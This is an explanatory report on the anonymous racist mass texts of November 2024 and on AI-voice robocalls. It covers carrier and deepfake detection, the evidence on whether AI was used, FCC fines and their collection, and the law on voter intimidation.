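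Calls in which an AI voice system holds a conversation may be harder to detect. Pattern-detection software treats a burst of very short calls as suspicious, and a system that answers questions might keep people on the line for as long as a real acquaintance would. The number of calls and the numbers dialled would still look unusual, so the software would probably lose only some of its ability to detect these calls. This is an inference from how the software works, and nobody appears to have tested it.

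Small, carefully targeted campaigns may be harder to block than large ones. Bercu told Congress that illegal calling had become more targeted and harder to identify. A few hundred personalised texts from a free number lack the volume and repetition that carriers look for. The main defence is then for the recipient to report the message, which a frightened person may not do.

### Can phone companies detect an artificial voice?

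Detecting an artificial voice requires analysing the sound of the call. STIR/SHAKEN's grades don't cover whether a caller is human, and call-pattern software doesn't analyse audio. Several companies sell software that does, often to call centres that need to check who is calling. Developers train it on real and generated recordings to recognise small irregularities that a listener would miss.

Deepfake detectors do much better in the laboratory than on recordings from the wild. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested leading open-source detectors on fakes that people had encountered on social media or submitted to a detection service in 2024. For audio, a standard score for how well detectors separate fakes from real recordings was 48% lower than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but still didn't match human forensic experts. The study didn't test live calls,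 where detection is probably harder because phone networks compress speech and discard some of the detail that a detector could use. Voice generators have improved since 2024, and detectors may have too.

Ordinary listeners are no substitute for a detector, since they did only a little better than guessing in the experiment by Barrington, Cooper and Farid. As with AI-written text, even a perfect detector would not be enough to identify threatening calls, because some lawful callers use artificial voices and some threats come from people. A detector is most useful when a caller claims to be a particular person, because an artificial voice is then good evidence that the claim is false.

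Carriers would also need permission to analyse what people say on the phone, which raises a bigger privacy problem than counting calls. Running the detector on the recipient's phone avoids some of that problem, because the recording doesn't have to leave the device. But the recipient would already have picked up, and the caller might finish making the threat before a warning appeared.

### When the defences block lawful messages

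Businesses and officials complain that the same defences stop messages people want. Ken Rhie, chief executive of the mass-texting company Trumpia, told McLaughlin that the industry had reacted too harshly to spam and its measures often block legitimate business. Brad Herrmann of Text-Em-All said that local governments use the service to warn of snowstorms and hurricanes, and that an office that hasn't registered before the season starts could still be waiting for approval when a storm arrives. Both men's companies sell mass texting and would gain from lighter rules, but Herrmann also thought the new systems were "actually pretty good".

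Phone companies handle so many lawful texts that their filters will inevitably make some mistakes. Political texts reached the tens of billions in 2026, according to *Political texts are surging in 2026* (Mesmer, 2026). A filter that wrongly blocked one in a thousand of ten billion lawful texts would stop ten million. Some of those could be reminders about polling places, so an overly strict filter might itself keep people from voting.

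FCC rules require phone companies to make all reasonable efforts not to block calls from emergency call centres and government emergency numbers. Companies may never block a 911 call unless they are certain it is unlawful. In October 2026 the FCC was considering a conservative group's request to loosen its rules on political robocalls, including those with AI voices, according to Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). If the FCC agreed, carriers would have to distinguish unlawful AI-voice calls from a larger number of lawful ones.

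Closing the gap in person-to-person texting would have even greater drawbacks. Free numbers help people on low incomes reach government services, and strict identity checks would exclude some of them. Scanning private messages would be an intrusion even if software did it, and the data would attract thieves. When McLaughlin reported on the texts in 2025, the American government was still investigating a Chinese hacking group that had broken into several phone companies and taken records of their customers' calls. The FCC acknowledges a similar risk in its proposals to have phone companies collect copies of identity documents from the owners of other phone companies.

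## Who sent the racist mass texts of November 2024, and was AI used?

Nobody has publicly identified the senders, and no investigator has published evidence that they used AI. The texts began on November 6, 2024, hours after news organisations declared Donald Trump the winner of the presidential election. Black Americans across the country received messages from unknown numbers saying they had been "selected to pick cotton at the nearest plantation". Many used the recipient's name, gave a time to be ready and said that a van or bus would come. Some ended with "Trump & Vance Administration", according to The Record's *Following Trump win, FBI warns of ‘slave plantation’ texts targeting African Americans* (2024). Trump's campaign denied any connection, and nobody has produced evidence of one. The polls had closed the day before, so the senders can't have been trying to keep people from voting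 in that election.

### Who received the texts

By November 8, people in more than 20 states had reported the texts, according to Williams, Forrest and colleagues in *Racist texts about slaves and ‘picking cotton’ sent to Black people*. A day later, people in at least 30 states and Washington, DC, had reported them, according to Faheid, Williams and colleagues in *Authorities work to find the source of racist texts*. Both counts include only places where someone reported the texts. Nobody has a full list of recipients, and the total number of texts is unknown.

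Many recipients were students, including some at the historically Black universities Hampton, Fisk and Claflin. A 12-year-old girl in Milwaukee got a text with her full name, and her grandmother asked how the senders had found it. At the University of Alabama, a first-year student cried and wanted to go home, and her friends planned their routes so they could walk to class together. Talaya Jones, a Black woman in New Jersey, thought her text was a joke until she learned that children were getting them too. The next day she got a similar email that addressed her by a racial slur.

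At the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, many recipients had taken part in pro-Palestinian protests that spring and already worried about strangers having their personal details. Samantha Greene, president of the Black Student Movement there, told McLaughlin that the texts also upset students who hadn't received one. This is only one person's account, but it supports the idea that a campaign aimed at a group frightens people it never contacts. Others were less alarmed. A Black news photographer in Virginia took his text for spam, and police in some areas called the messages low-level threats. The FBI said it had no reports of violence resulting from the texts.

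Other versions threatened Hispanic and LGBTQ people. The FBI announced these on November 15, but at least some had gone out earlier. Before then, a Los Angeles mother had told reporters that her son's Hispanic friends were getting texts about deportation while he got one about a plantation. On November 10, Diana Brier, a lesbian, received a text telling her to check in for transport to an "LGB re-education camp", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *New wave of offensive texts targets Hispanic, LGBTQ+ people* (2024). The text cited an executive order and the date of Trump's inauguration. Brier knew it was fake, but the detail unsettled her and made her worry about what the new government might do.

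Juan Proaño, head of the civil rights group League of United Latin American Citizens, thought the messages to Latinos were becoming more sophisticated. Their wording varied, and some included the recipient's first name and last initial, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *The FBI is investigating post-election text threats sent to Latino, LGBTQ people* (2024). Many of the messages reported to his group had gone to students in California.

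### How the texts got through

McLaughlin's reconstruction for NPR in February 2025, based on interviews with nearly a dozen people in the texting business, is the fullest public account. Executives worked out that 15 to 20 ordinary ten-digit numbers had sent the texts. Some came from TextNow, which lets people sign up with just an email address, and others from Google Voice, a similar service. Google said it had acted against "fewer than 100" accounts that broke its rules, which is consistent with the executives' count, though neither figure covers the emails.

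Texting companies that serve businesses mostly kept the senders out. An attempt to use toll-free numbers failed. At 3:52 p.m. on November 6, someone calling themselves Amy Jones opened an account with TextSpot, a mass-texting company in Michigan, and tried to send a test message about a plantation. The company's AI filter flagged the wording and blocked the message, according to Michigan Public's *FBI says hateful texts were also sent to Hispanic and LGBTQ community* (2024). The senders also opened a trial account at Text-Em-All and used it to text themselves. The carriers flagged that text and contacted the company. The senders could not have gone beyond the trial because they had not registered a campaign.

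The free-number services were the weak point, because the registration rules for business texts don't cover messages that look personal. TextNow says it closed the accounts within an hour of learning about them, but by then people had received the texts. Filters caught some of the messages early, which is how executives first learned of the campaign. Carriers blocked thousands more, but only once they knew what was happening, according to their trade group. The texts reached people in 30 states from 15 to 20 numbers, so each number probably texted many strangers. Carriers' software is supposed to detect that pattern but seems not to have done so quickly enough.

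The senders also hid their location. Louisiana's investigators traced some messages to a virtual private network (VPN) in Poland. A VPN routes a user's internet traffic through a computer somewhere else. Liz Murrill, the state's attorney general, warned against reading much into the Polish link, saying, "They could be coming from Napoleonville, Louisiana, for all we know." The TextSpot account was linked to an internet address near Philadelphia, which could also have been a disguise.

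### Professionals or pranksters?

One of McLaughlin's anonymous sources called the campaign a determined attack on several companies' systems and said it was "definitely not a bunch of kids playing". The source suspected that someone was testing the network for a later attack. Texts have been used as a weapon before. Early in Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Ukrainians received fake texts saying that cash machines had stopped working, and hackers knocked banks' websites offline at the same time.

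Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, took up this argument in a letter to the attorney general and the FBI director (Ossoff, 2025, *Sen. Ossoff Letter Regarding Discriminatory Texts*). He thought the free numbers, disguised locations, abandoned accounts and attempts on several companies at once suggested professional criminals who knew the texting business.

The evidence that professionals sent the texts is weaker than it seems. An amateur who was turned away by one company and tried the next would leave much the same trail, and free numbers and VPNs are consumer products. The senders also entered their message in plain words into trial accounts at companies that check for abuse, which a professional would probably have avoided. Still, they kept trying until something worked, and two years later nobody has publicly named them.

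More than one group may also have been involved. Officials did not know whether the people who texted Black recipients also sent the later texts to Hispanic and LGBTQ people. Screenshots spread widely on social media, so anyone with a free number could have sent similar messages. Executives thought the senders had avoided slurs to get past filters, but Jones's email used one and so did some of the texts, according to CityBeat, a Cincinnati newspaper. That looks like the work of several people with different habits, though email and text filters also differ.

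The source of the names is just as unclear. The Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors hate groups, thought the senders might have bought a list of numbers from a company and was trying to find out which one. But Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, told Alexander and O'Brien that mass texts usually rely on data about adults, and some of these texts named children. A leak of school records would explain how the senders got the children's names, but not those of working adults. The targeting was also imperfect. Murrill, who is white, received one of the messages at her personal email address. According to Fortune (2024), a 16-year-old in California was told to report to a "plantation" in North Carolina at an address that belonged to a museum.

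### Was AI used?

The texts varied, which is one reason to suspect a language model. Faheid and colleagues, Michigan Public and CityBeat describe these versions:

| Recipient | Transport | Time | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girl, 12, Milwaukee | Yellow van | Ten o'clock | Full name |
| Boy, 15, Los Angeles | Black van | 6 p.m. | "Group B" |
| Boy, 17, St. Louis | Brown van | Not reported | Came from a local-looking number |
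| TextSpot test message | None | Midnight, November 12 | "Group A" |
| University of Cincinnati student | Pickup from a named dormitory | 11:59 p.m., December 31 | "Slave for the year of 2025" |

Mail merge could produce most of these differences. A template with four vehicles, five times and 26 group letters gives 520 versions, even before names are added. Cardinal & Pine (2024), a North Carolina news site, reported that one Asian recipient was told to "pick rice", a change a sender could make by replacing one word.

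The parts of the messages that stayed the same are better evidence. People in Wisconsin, Alabama, Virginia and New Jersey all received the phrase "selected to pick cotton at the nearest plantation". A model writing a new message for each person would normally have reworded that too. The senders therefore probably worked from a shared text, although a model could have written the first draft and saved them a few minutes.

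The mistakes also suggest human typing. The TextSpot message, in the version the company's chief executive gave reporters, misspelled "plantation" the third time it appeared. Jones's text referred to "executive slave catchers", while the Milwaukee girl's said that "executive slaves" would collect her, which looks like a copy with a word missing. Language models seldom make errors like these unless someone asks for them. But a person could have introduced the errors while retyping a machine's draft, so they are not conclusive.

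The Cincinnati text needed more than a template because the sender knew where the student lived, a detail that either an AI model or a classmate could have added. The text about the re-education camp was also largely new, but someone only had to write it once.

A mother near Houston first took her daughter's text for an automated one, but screenshots from her daughter's friends showed that the sender often answered when students wrote back, according to Williams and colleagues. These replies are harder to explain with mail merge. A chatbot could have written them, or a few people with phones could have if only a small share of recipients wrote back. The wording of the replies might show which, but investigators have not published any.

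The only hint of voice cloning is a report from The Record that at least one person got a voicemail with a similar message in Trump's voice. The voice could have been a clone, an impressionist or an edit of real recordings. Even if it was cloned, one voicemail would be weak evidence of how the many texts were made.

Some of the suspicion that AI was used may come from software researcher Cori Faklaris's remarks about using machine learning to guess people's race. Such software does not write messages, and Faklaris was describing a likely method without having seen the senders' files. The only confirmed use of AI in the case was by the companies trying to block the texts.

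Investigators haven't mentioned AI, but they have released so little information that this is weak evidence that the senders didn't use it. The wording of the messages is somewhat stronger evidence, because it suggests that a few people edited and copied a short text.

### What investigators have said since

The FBI, the Justice Department and the FCC responded within two days. The FCC's chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, said its enforcement staff were investigating. The Maryland Attorney General's office, in *Civil Rights Division of the Office of Attorney General Requests that Victims* (2024), asked recipients to come forward, and Murrill assigned Louisiana's state investigators to the case. Ohio's attorney general, Dave Yost, announced an inquiry. Faklaris expected the authorities to find it "relatively easy" to trace the texts.

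McLaughlin reported in February 2025 that the leads had quickly run out, partly because the senders had never registered a campaign. They might also be abroad, where American police would find it harder to arrest them. Ossoff asked the Justice Department for a full investigation in December 2024 and again in May 2025. In June the FBI said its policy was to "neither confirm nor deny" investigations, according to The College Fix's *FBI silent seven months later on nationwide racist texts*. The bureau had openly discussed its work on the texts the previous November, though.

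The FBI would not share updates a year after the texts were sent, according to The College Fix's *FBI won’t share updates one year after racist texts*. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, said it had received no formal updates, and Yost's office did not answer repeated questions about the Ohio inquiry. Nancy Savage, a former FBI agent, told the site that the public usually learns about such cases only from charges and trials. The FBI may therefore still have been investigating, although no charges had become public.

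According to the *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025), the only person the FCC fined under the main robocall and spoofing laws in 2024 was Steve Kramer, for the fake Biden calls. The racist texts went out less than eight weeks before the year ended, so a fine by then would have been very quick. The FCC has four years to act on deliberate violations, so it could fine the senders until November 2028 if the texts broke those laws. As of early December 2026, no agency appears to have announced an arrest, a charge or a fine over the texts.

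The unidentified senders used free phone numbers, a list of names and a few short texts to reach people in at least 30 states, and nobody has shown that they used AI.

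## What do communications laws forbid, and are the fines paid?

American communications law mostly regulates how people place calls, not what they say. The two federal statutes that matter most for intimidation campaigns are the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), which restricts calls that use an artificial or recorded voice, and the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which forbids showing a false number in order to do harm. The FCC enforces both with fines, called forfeitures, which robocallers rarely pay.

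### What the two statutes cover

Under the TCPA, a caller who uses an autodialer or an artificial or recorded voice to reach a mobile phone needs the recipient's consent, except in an emergency or where the FCC has made an exemption. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), a guide for members of Congress, an autodialer is equipment that can store or produce phone numbers with a random or sequential number generator. The consent rule applies regardless of the caller's motive or the subject of the call.

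Home landlines get less protection. The FCC has allowed noncommercial recorded calls to them since 1992. According to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), the conditions on these calls include a limit of three to the same line in 30 days and an automated way to opt out. On any phone, a message in a recorded or artificial voice must begin with the caller's name, which an organiser hiding their identity is unlikely to give.

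People who receive illegal robocalls can also sue the caller for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. At $500 each, 85,000 calls would cost the caller $42.5 million, but the recipients would first have to find out who called.

The Truth in Caller ID Act forbids showing misleading caller information, in calls or texts, with "the intent to defraud, cause harm, or wrongfully obtain anything of value". Without that intent, spoofing is legal, so a doctor can call from a personal phone and show the surgery's number, and a domestic violence shelter can hide its number.

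The same frightening message may therefore break both statutes, one or neither, depending on how the organiser sends it:

| Method | TCPA | Truth in Caller ID Act |
|---|---|---|
| A person dials by hand and shows their real number | Not covered | Not covered |
| An AI voice calls mobiles without consent and shows a real number | Violation | Not covered |
| A person dials by hand and shows a false number | Not covered | Violation |
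| An AI voice calls mobiles without consent and shows a false number | Violation | Violation |
| A person texts a chosen list from a real number | Probably not covered | Not covered |

Neither statute punishes a message for being hateful. A separate federal law makes it a crime to call or message anonymously with intent to abuse, threaten or harass, but only when the target is a specific person, so it fits stalking better than calls to a whole town.

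### The Rhodes case

In January 2021 the FCC fined Scott Rhodes $9,918,000 under the Truth in Caller ID Act, or $2,000 for each of 4,959 calls its staff had checked. The law allows up to $10,000 a call, so the FCC could have asked for about $49.6 million.

Rhodes did not pay, and the Justice Department sued him that September in Montana. Two years later it asked the court to rule without a trial. The judge reviewed the evidence from scratch, agreed with the FCC and in 2024 ordered Rhodes to pay the full amount, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Court Enters $9.9M Penalty and Injunction Against Man*. The judge also issued an injunction against future violations. This may prove more useful than the fine, because a judge can jail someone who defies an injunction, even if they have no money.

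Rhodes lost his appeal on June 9, 2026, nearly eight years after the calls to Brooklyn. He argued that he had not placed the calls himself, but the Ninth Circuit said that the law covers anyone who causes a false number to appear, and that the calls came from accounts and platforms associated with him. On that reading, an organiser can't escape liability by hiring a dialling company.

He also argued that the law violated his right to free speech. The judges said he was liable because of the false numbers and the harm associated with them, not because of his views. They cited a 2019 ruling, *United States v. Waggy*, which treated placing calls with a specific intent to harass as conduct, not expression. They also rejected his claim that the fine was excessive, pointing to the number of calls, his repeated conduct and the fact that he had hidden his identity.

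The line between conduct and content is less clear than the opinion makes it seem. The government had to show that Rhodes meant to cause harm, and the best evidence of that was what he recorded and whom he sent it to. If he had used the same false numbers to remind people about rubbish collection, the FCC would have had no case. A hateful message is not itself an offence under the Act, but it can help prove that the caller meant harm. The judges did not discuss this overlap, and their decision is not binding precedent.

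### How a fine becomes a debt

The FCC begins by sending the accused a notice that sets out the violations and proposes a fine. After considering the reply, it can issue a forfeiture order. The recipient can then pay and appeal to an appeals court that largely accepts the FCC's findings of fact, or do nothing. The FCC cannot collect the money itself, so it refers unpaid fines to the Justice Department, which has five years from the date of the order to sue.

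On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled on whether this procedure is constitutional. The FCC had fined four phone companies for failing to protect their customers' location data. T-Mobile owed about $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and Sprint $12 million. The companies paid, then argued that the FCC had denied them the jury trial that the Seventh Amendment guarantees. They relied on *SEC v. Jarkesy*, a 2024 decision that stopped the Securities and Exchange Commission from using in-house judges to impose penalties for securities fraud.

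The companies lost eight to one. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Court saw no violation because an FCC order does not require anyone to pay. The FCC cannot seize money, no interest builds up, and the agency may not hold an unpaid fine against someone in its other proceedings. The defendant must pay only if the government wins in court, where a jury is available.

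The government also has to prove its whole case again. Some lower courts had let defendants dispute the facts but not the FCC's reading of the law. The Supreme Court held that defendants can dispute both, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis, *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026). Justice Thomas agreed with the majority about the Seventh Amendment but dissented because he would have refunded the companies, which he thought had paid in the honest belief that they had to.

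The decision preserves the FCC's power to fine people but makes it clearer that they can ignore the fine until the government sues. The Congressional Research Service expects that more of them may do so. Unlike someone who sends anonymous threats, a large phone company still has reasons to settle, since it deals with the FCC constantly and cares about its reputation. Lingo, which carried the fake Biden calls, agreed to pay $1 million.

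A new hearing does not have to be a full trial. Rhodes never faced a jury because the judge found that the important evidence was not in dispute.

### Is an AI voice "artificial"?

Congress did not define "artificial or prerecorded voice" when it passed the TCPA in 1991. On February 8, 2024, less than three weeks after the fake Biden calls, the FCC ruled unanimously that the phrase covers AI-generated human voices. The ruling confirmed that calling mobiles with an AI voice requires the same consent as calling them with a recording, but it created no new offence.

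A year later, the Supreme Court weakened rulings of this kind in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a case about advertising faxes. Many courts had treated the FCC's interpretations of the TCPA as binding in private lawsuits because the Hobbs Act reserves direct challenges to FCC orders for the appeals courts. The justices held, six to three, that a trial judge in a civil case must interpret the statute independently, respecting the FCC's view without being bound by it. Under the AT&T decision, judges have the same freedom when the government sues to collect a fine.

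A defendant can therefore argue that the FCC was wrong about AI voices, but would probably lose. A computer-generated voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. If the organiser makes the audio in advance, as in the fake Biden calls, the call also uses a prerecorded voice, so a court need not decide what "artificial" means.

An AI system that holds a live conversation is a harder case, because nothing is prerecorded. A defendant could argue that Congress had in mind machines that deliver one-way messages, and that software able to listen and answer is more like a human caller. The statute's text doesn't make that distinction, so this argument also looks weak, but a judge doesn't have to follow the FCC and could accept it.

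The FCC issued its fine for the fake Biden calls under the Truth in Caller ID Act because they used a false number, so the fine did not depend on the AI ruling.

In August 2024 the FCC also proposed requiring callers to disclose when they use AI. A bill in Congress would require disclosure when a robocaller uses AI to imitate a human, and would raise some TCPA fines. A disclosure rule would help against callers who care about the law, and would give the FCC another violation to cite against the others.

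### Why most threatening texts fall outside the TCPA

The FCC decided in 2003 that a text to a mobile phone counts as a call. In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), the Supreme Court noted that neither side disputed this. Since the McKesson ruling, judges have been free to disagree with the FCC. In the summer of 2025, federal trial judges in Illinois and Florida held that texts are not "telephone calls" under the part of the TCPA that lets people sue over unwanted sales calls, while a judge in Oregon held that they are.

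That dispute mainly concerns advertising. For threats sent by text, the bigger obstacle is the meaning of "voice" in the TCPA. The appeals courts for the Second and Ninth Circuits have both held that it means something a person can hear, so a text written by a language model does not have an artificial voice.

A text can still break the TCPA if the sender uses an autodialer. But in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) the Supreme Court held that equipment counts as an autodialer only if it uses a random or sequential number generator, so software that texts a stored list of chosen people doesn't qualify. Demographic targeting requires such a list, so an organiser who picks recipients by race or religion is less likely to break this rule than one who texts numbers at random.

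The racist texts of November 2024 probably fall into this gap. Many addressed people by name, which suggests the senders worked from a list, and the texts came from working numbers. Unless investigators find that the senders used a number generator or false numbers, neither statute seems to apply.

A petition now before the FCC would narrow the gap by treating a texting system as an autodialer if a person does nothing but click "send" for thousands of messages an hour. Joe Shields filed it in May 2026, and the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) invited public comment. Even if the FCC agreed, judges would not have to follow its ruling and would still be bound by *Duguid*.

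### The request to exempt political calls

The same notice asked for comments on a petition to loosen the rules, which Club for Growth had filed with the FCC on August 31. The conservative group, which campaigns for lower taxes and planned to spend $175 million on the 2026 midterms, wanted all political callers to be allowed to make noncommercial calls to mobile phones using recorded or AI voices without the recipient's consent.

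Club for Growth offered to accept the limits that already apply to landlines, including three calls per line in 30 days, and to ensure that recipients paid nothing. It said AI callers would help it reach voters in more languages and argued that "Current TCPA rules chill important political speech." Its president, David McIntosh, wanted political calls treated like calls about package deliveries, bank accounts and doctor's appointments.

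The group also rejected the word "robocall" because a person starts each call before an AI agent takes over, Shepardson (2026) reported for Reuters in *Conservative anti-tax group seeks FCC approval for AI robocalls*. This makes no difference under the TCPA, which restricts autodialers and artificial voices separately, so a call that a person dials still needs consent if it uses an artificial voice.

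In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court held that a TCPA exception for calls collecting government debts violated the First Amendment because it favoured one subject over others, including politics. The Court struck down the exception but kept the general ban, so the political consultants who brought the case still could not make their robocalls. An exemption for political calls alone would also favour one subject, so a charity or a pollster might challenge it on the same grounds.

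Opponents objected mainly to the timing. Anna Gomez, a Democratic member of the FCC, said that approval would "bring chaos so close to Election Day". Rouzer (2026), writing for the National Consumer Law Center in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, warned about fakes of recognisable voices. Common Cause, Public Citizen and other groups also urged the FCC to refuse, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, joined them as the comment period closed.

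Some laws against deceiving and intimidating voters would still apply, but Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology said the change could weaken a major deterrent, Ali Swenson reported for the Associated Press. The consent rule is easier to enforce than those laws because the FCC does not have to prove what the caller intended. The proposed limits on the number of calls would do little to replace it, since an organiser can frighten people with a single call to each.

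The FCC did not act before the comment period ended on October 19. EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying the agency had no plans to issue an order. On October 28, six days before the election, the docket contained neither a grant nor a denial, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026). The FCC could still return to the idea before a later election.

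### How much of the money arrives

The FCC imposed $208 million in robocall and telemarketing fines over four years and collected $6,790, or about 0.003%, according to records the Wall Street Journal requested in 2019 (Harton, 2019).

Few cases lead to a fine. Commsrisk's *FCC Withheld Data from 2024 Robocall Report to US Government* quotes the FCC's annual reports, which list two forfeiture orders in 2020, two in 2021, none in 2022 and three in 2023. The FCC issued one more in 2024. Over those five years it received about 211,000 complaints alleging harmful spoofing, though many may have been about the same callers. All eight orders appear on the FCC's list of unpaid fines that it referred to the Justice Department.

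Between January 2018 and November 2023, the FCC referred nine of these fines to the Justice Department, which actively tried to collect two. The Congressional Research Service says that the department often cannot find the people responsible, or decides that other cases matter more. Some of those it does find have no money. In 2024 the department agreed to a $10 million penalty with a company that had helped carry billions of illegal robocalls, then suspended payment because the company could not afford it.

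Robocallers also benefit when the government delays suing. The FCC issued four of the ten orders on its list in 2018 and 2020, so the five-year limit has passed and the government can no longer sue over them if it hasn't already. Adrian Abramovich, whom the FCC fined $120 million for nearly 100 million robocalls, said in a press interview that he was waiting for the government to sue so that he could defend himself or settle for less.

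Official accounts conflict on whether the government collected the Rhodes fine. The Congressional Research Service says that the Justice Department "recovered" the $9.9 million in 2024, but the FCC reports that neither it nor the Justice Department collected anything that year under these laws. The Justice Department announced only that the court had entered the penalty, and Rhodes was still appealing in 2026. Most likely, the government won the judgment in 2024 but had not received the money.

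The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices telemarketing, has done much better than the FCC. It has recovered more than $178 million in civil penalties from 147 resolved cases, according to the National Law Review. Gizmodo took an earlier FTC total as a sign that defendants' lack of money does not fully explain the FCC's record. But the FTC's cases involve telemarketers, who are more likely to have money to seize than the organisers of intimidation campaigns. Those campaigns usually bring in no income, so even a determined collector might recover little.

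Congress cannot simply let the FCC seize fines before a court hearing, because that power would meet the same objection as the securities regulator's penalties did in *Jarkesy*. The AT&T decision rested on the fact that nobody has to pay before such a hearing. Congress could let the FCC file its own lawsuits, which would end its dependence on the Justice Department's priorities. Another bill would require phone companies to post a bond before they can do business. That would secure some money before a campaign starts, but it would come from the carriers, not the organisers.

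The table lists the ten fines for robocalls and spoofing that the FCC had referred to the Justice Department by the end of 2024, which total about $912 million. The largest was for more than five billion car-warranty calls, according to Techdirt's *FCC Hits Robocall Scammers With $300 Million Fine*, and equals about six cents a call. Rhodes's fine was $289 for each of the 34,277 calls he placed in 2018. The three fines for political or intimidating calls, against Rhodes, against Kramer, and jointly against Burkman and Wohl, make up about $21 million of the total.

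| Who the FCC fined | Year | Fine | Collected, as far as records to the end of 2024 show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adrian Abramovich | 2018 | $120 million | At most $6,790 by 2019; nothing in 2024 |
| Philip Roesel | 2018 | $82 million | At most $6,790 by 2019; nothing in 2024 |
| Affordable Enterprises of Arizona | 2020 | $37.5 million | Nothing in 2024 |
| Kenneth Moser | 2020 | $10 million | Nothing in 2024 |
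| Scott Rhodes | 2021 | $9.9 million | Nothing in 2024 |
| John Spiller, Jakob Mears and their companies | 2021 | $225 million | Nothing in 2024 |
| Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl | 2023 | $5.1 million | Nothing in 2023 or 2024 |
| Sumco Panama and related companies | 2023 | $300 million | Nothing in 2023 or 2024 |
| Thomas Dorsher and his companies | 2023 | $116 million | Nothing in 2023 or 2024 |
| Steve Kramer | 2024 | $6 million | Nothing in 2024 |

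## When does intimidating voters break the law?

Threatening violence to keep someone from voting is illegal everywhere in the United States, but the law on false warnings is much less settled. In 2020 Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl sent out a recorded warning that postal voting would expose people to the police, debt collectors and forced vaccination. A federal judge in New York held that this was a true threat, a category of speech that the First Amendment does not protect. Michigan's highest court later held that the same recording was not a threat. Both courts still let the cases against the two men go ahead, under different laws.

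### What the main laws forbid

Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act bars private citizens as well as officials from intimidating voters. It is a civil law, so it carries no prison sentence, and judges mostly enforce it by ordering people to stop or to correct what they said.

Several federal judges have held that a plaintiff need not prove intent under Section 11(b). An earlier law, the Civil Rights Act of 1957, forbids intimidation "for the purpose of interfering" with the right to vote. Congress left those words out of Section 11(b) eight years later, and Attorney General Nicholas Katzenbach testified that nobody would have to prove a purpose. The U.S. Department of Justice took the same view in its *United States proposed conclusions of law* (2023).

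Judge Victor Marrero's ruling against Burkman and Wohl, *National Coalition on Black Civic Participation v. Wohl* (FindLaw), has the fullest discussion of what counts as intimidation. Marrero asked whether a reasonable recipient who knew the context would see the message as a threat of injury meant to deter voting. The injury can be nonphysical, such as arrest, debt, surveillance or the release of personal information. The organiser need not have a racial motive.

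Plaintiffs can still lose under this broad test. Fair Fight, a voting-rights group, sued the organisers of mass challenges to voters' eligibility in Georgia. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia (2024) expressed concern about the defendants' actions early in the case, but found after a trial that Fair Fight had not proved a violation of Section 11(b).

Congress passed the Ku Klux Klan Act in 1871 to stop organised violence against Black Southerners and their allies. One clause forbids two or more people from conspiring to use force, intimidation or threats to stop a citizen from supporting a candidate in a federal election. Injured people can sue for damages. Burkman and Wohl argued that the voters suing them could not use the Act because those voters were all white. Marrero replied that a different clause of the Act requires a racial motive.

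Federal prosecutors can use several criminal laws. Under one, intimidating someone in order to interfere with their vote in a federal election carries up to a year in prison. Another carries up to five years for knowingly and wilfully intimidating people who vote or register. Section 241 of the federal criminal code, a law from the same era as the Klan Act, punishes conspiracies to "injure, oppress, threaten, or intimidate" people in the exercise of their rights. States have their own laws, and Michigan's forbids deterring a voter by "bribery, menace, or other corrupt means or device".

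| Law | Who can bring a case | What they must prove about intent | Does a false warning count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11(b) | The US attorney general and, so far, private people | Nothing, according to several judges | Yes, in Marrero's ruling |
| Ku Klux Klan Act | Injured people | That at least two people agreed to intimidate | Yes, in Marrero's ruling |
| Civil Rights Act of 1957 | The US attorney general; New York's attorney general also used it against Burkman and Wohl | A purpose of interfering with voting | Yes, in Marrero's ruling |
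| Federal voter-intimidation crimes | Federal prosecutors | A purpose of interfering, or knowing and wilful conduct | Unsettled |
| Section 241 | Federal prosecutors | An agreement to interfere with a right | Unsettled |
| Michigan's election law | State prosecutors | An attempt to deter or influence a vote and, where the case rests only on speech, a deliberate falsehood | Yes, if it concerns voting requirements or procedures |

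### Can voters still sue?

Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act does not explicitly say that private people can sue. Courts have generally let them, but courts also used to allow private suits under the rest of the Act, and that is changing.

The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has ruled that private people cannot sue under Section 2, the Act's general ban on racial discrimination in voting. In 2025 it said the same of Section 208, which lets voters who have a disability or cannot read get help with their ballots. On June 22, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review the Section 208 decision. It therefore stands in Arkansas, Iowa, Minnesota, Missouri, Nebraska, North Dakota and South Dakota, according to the public radio station WMRA (2026). No other federal appeals court has agreed with the Eighth Circuit, according to NPR's *Supreme Court allows a ruling that ends a tool to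 protect minority* (2026). A month before declining that review, the Supreme Court sent two Section 2 cases back to lower courts without deciding who may sue, according to OPB's *The Supreme Court avoids taking up a fight over Voting Rights Act* (2026).

None of these decisions concerns Section 11(b), and legal scholars disagree about whether courts would let individuals sue under it. The director of Florida State University's election law centre argues in *Section 12 as a Guide to Private Rights of Action* that the section creates no right that individuals can enforce. *Curbing Private Enforcement of the Voting Rights Act*, published by the Michigan Law Review, finds significant agreement that it does, because it protects "any person" who votes. The Supreme Court requires wording of that kind for a private lawsuit, though it may not be enough.

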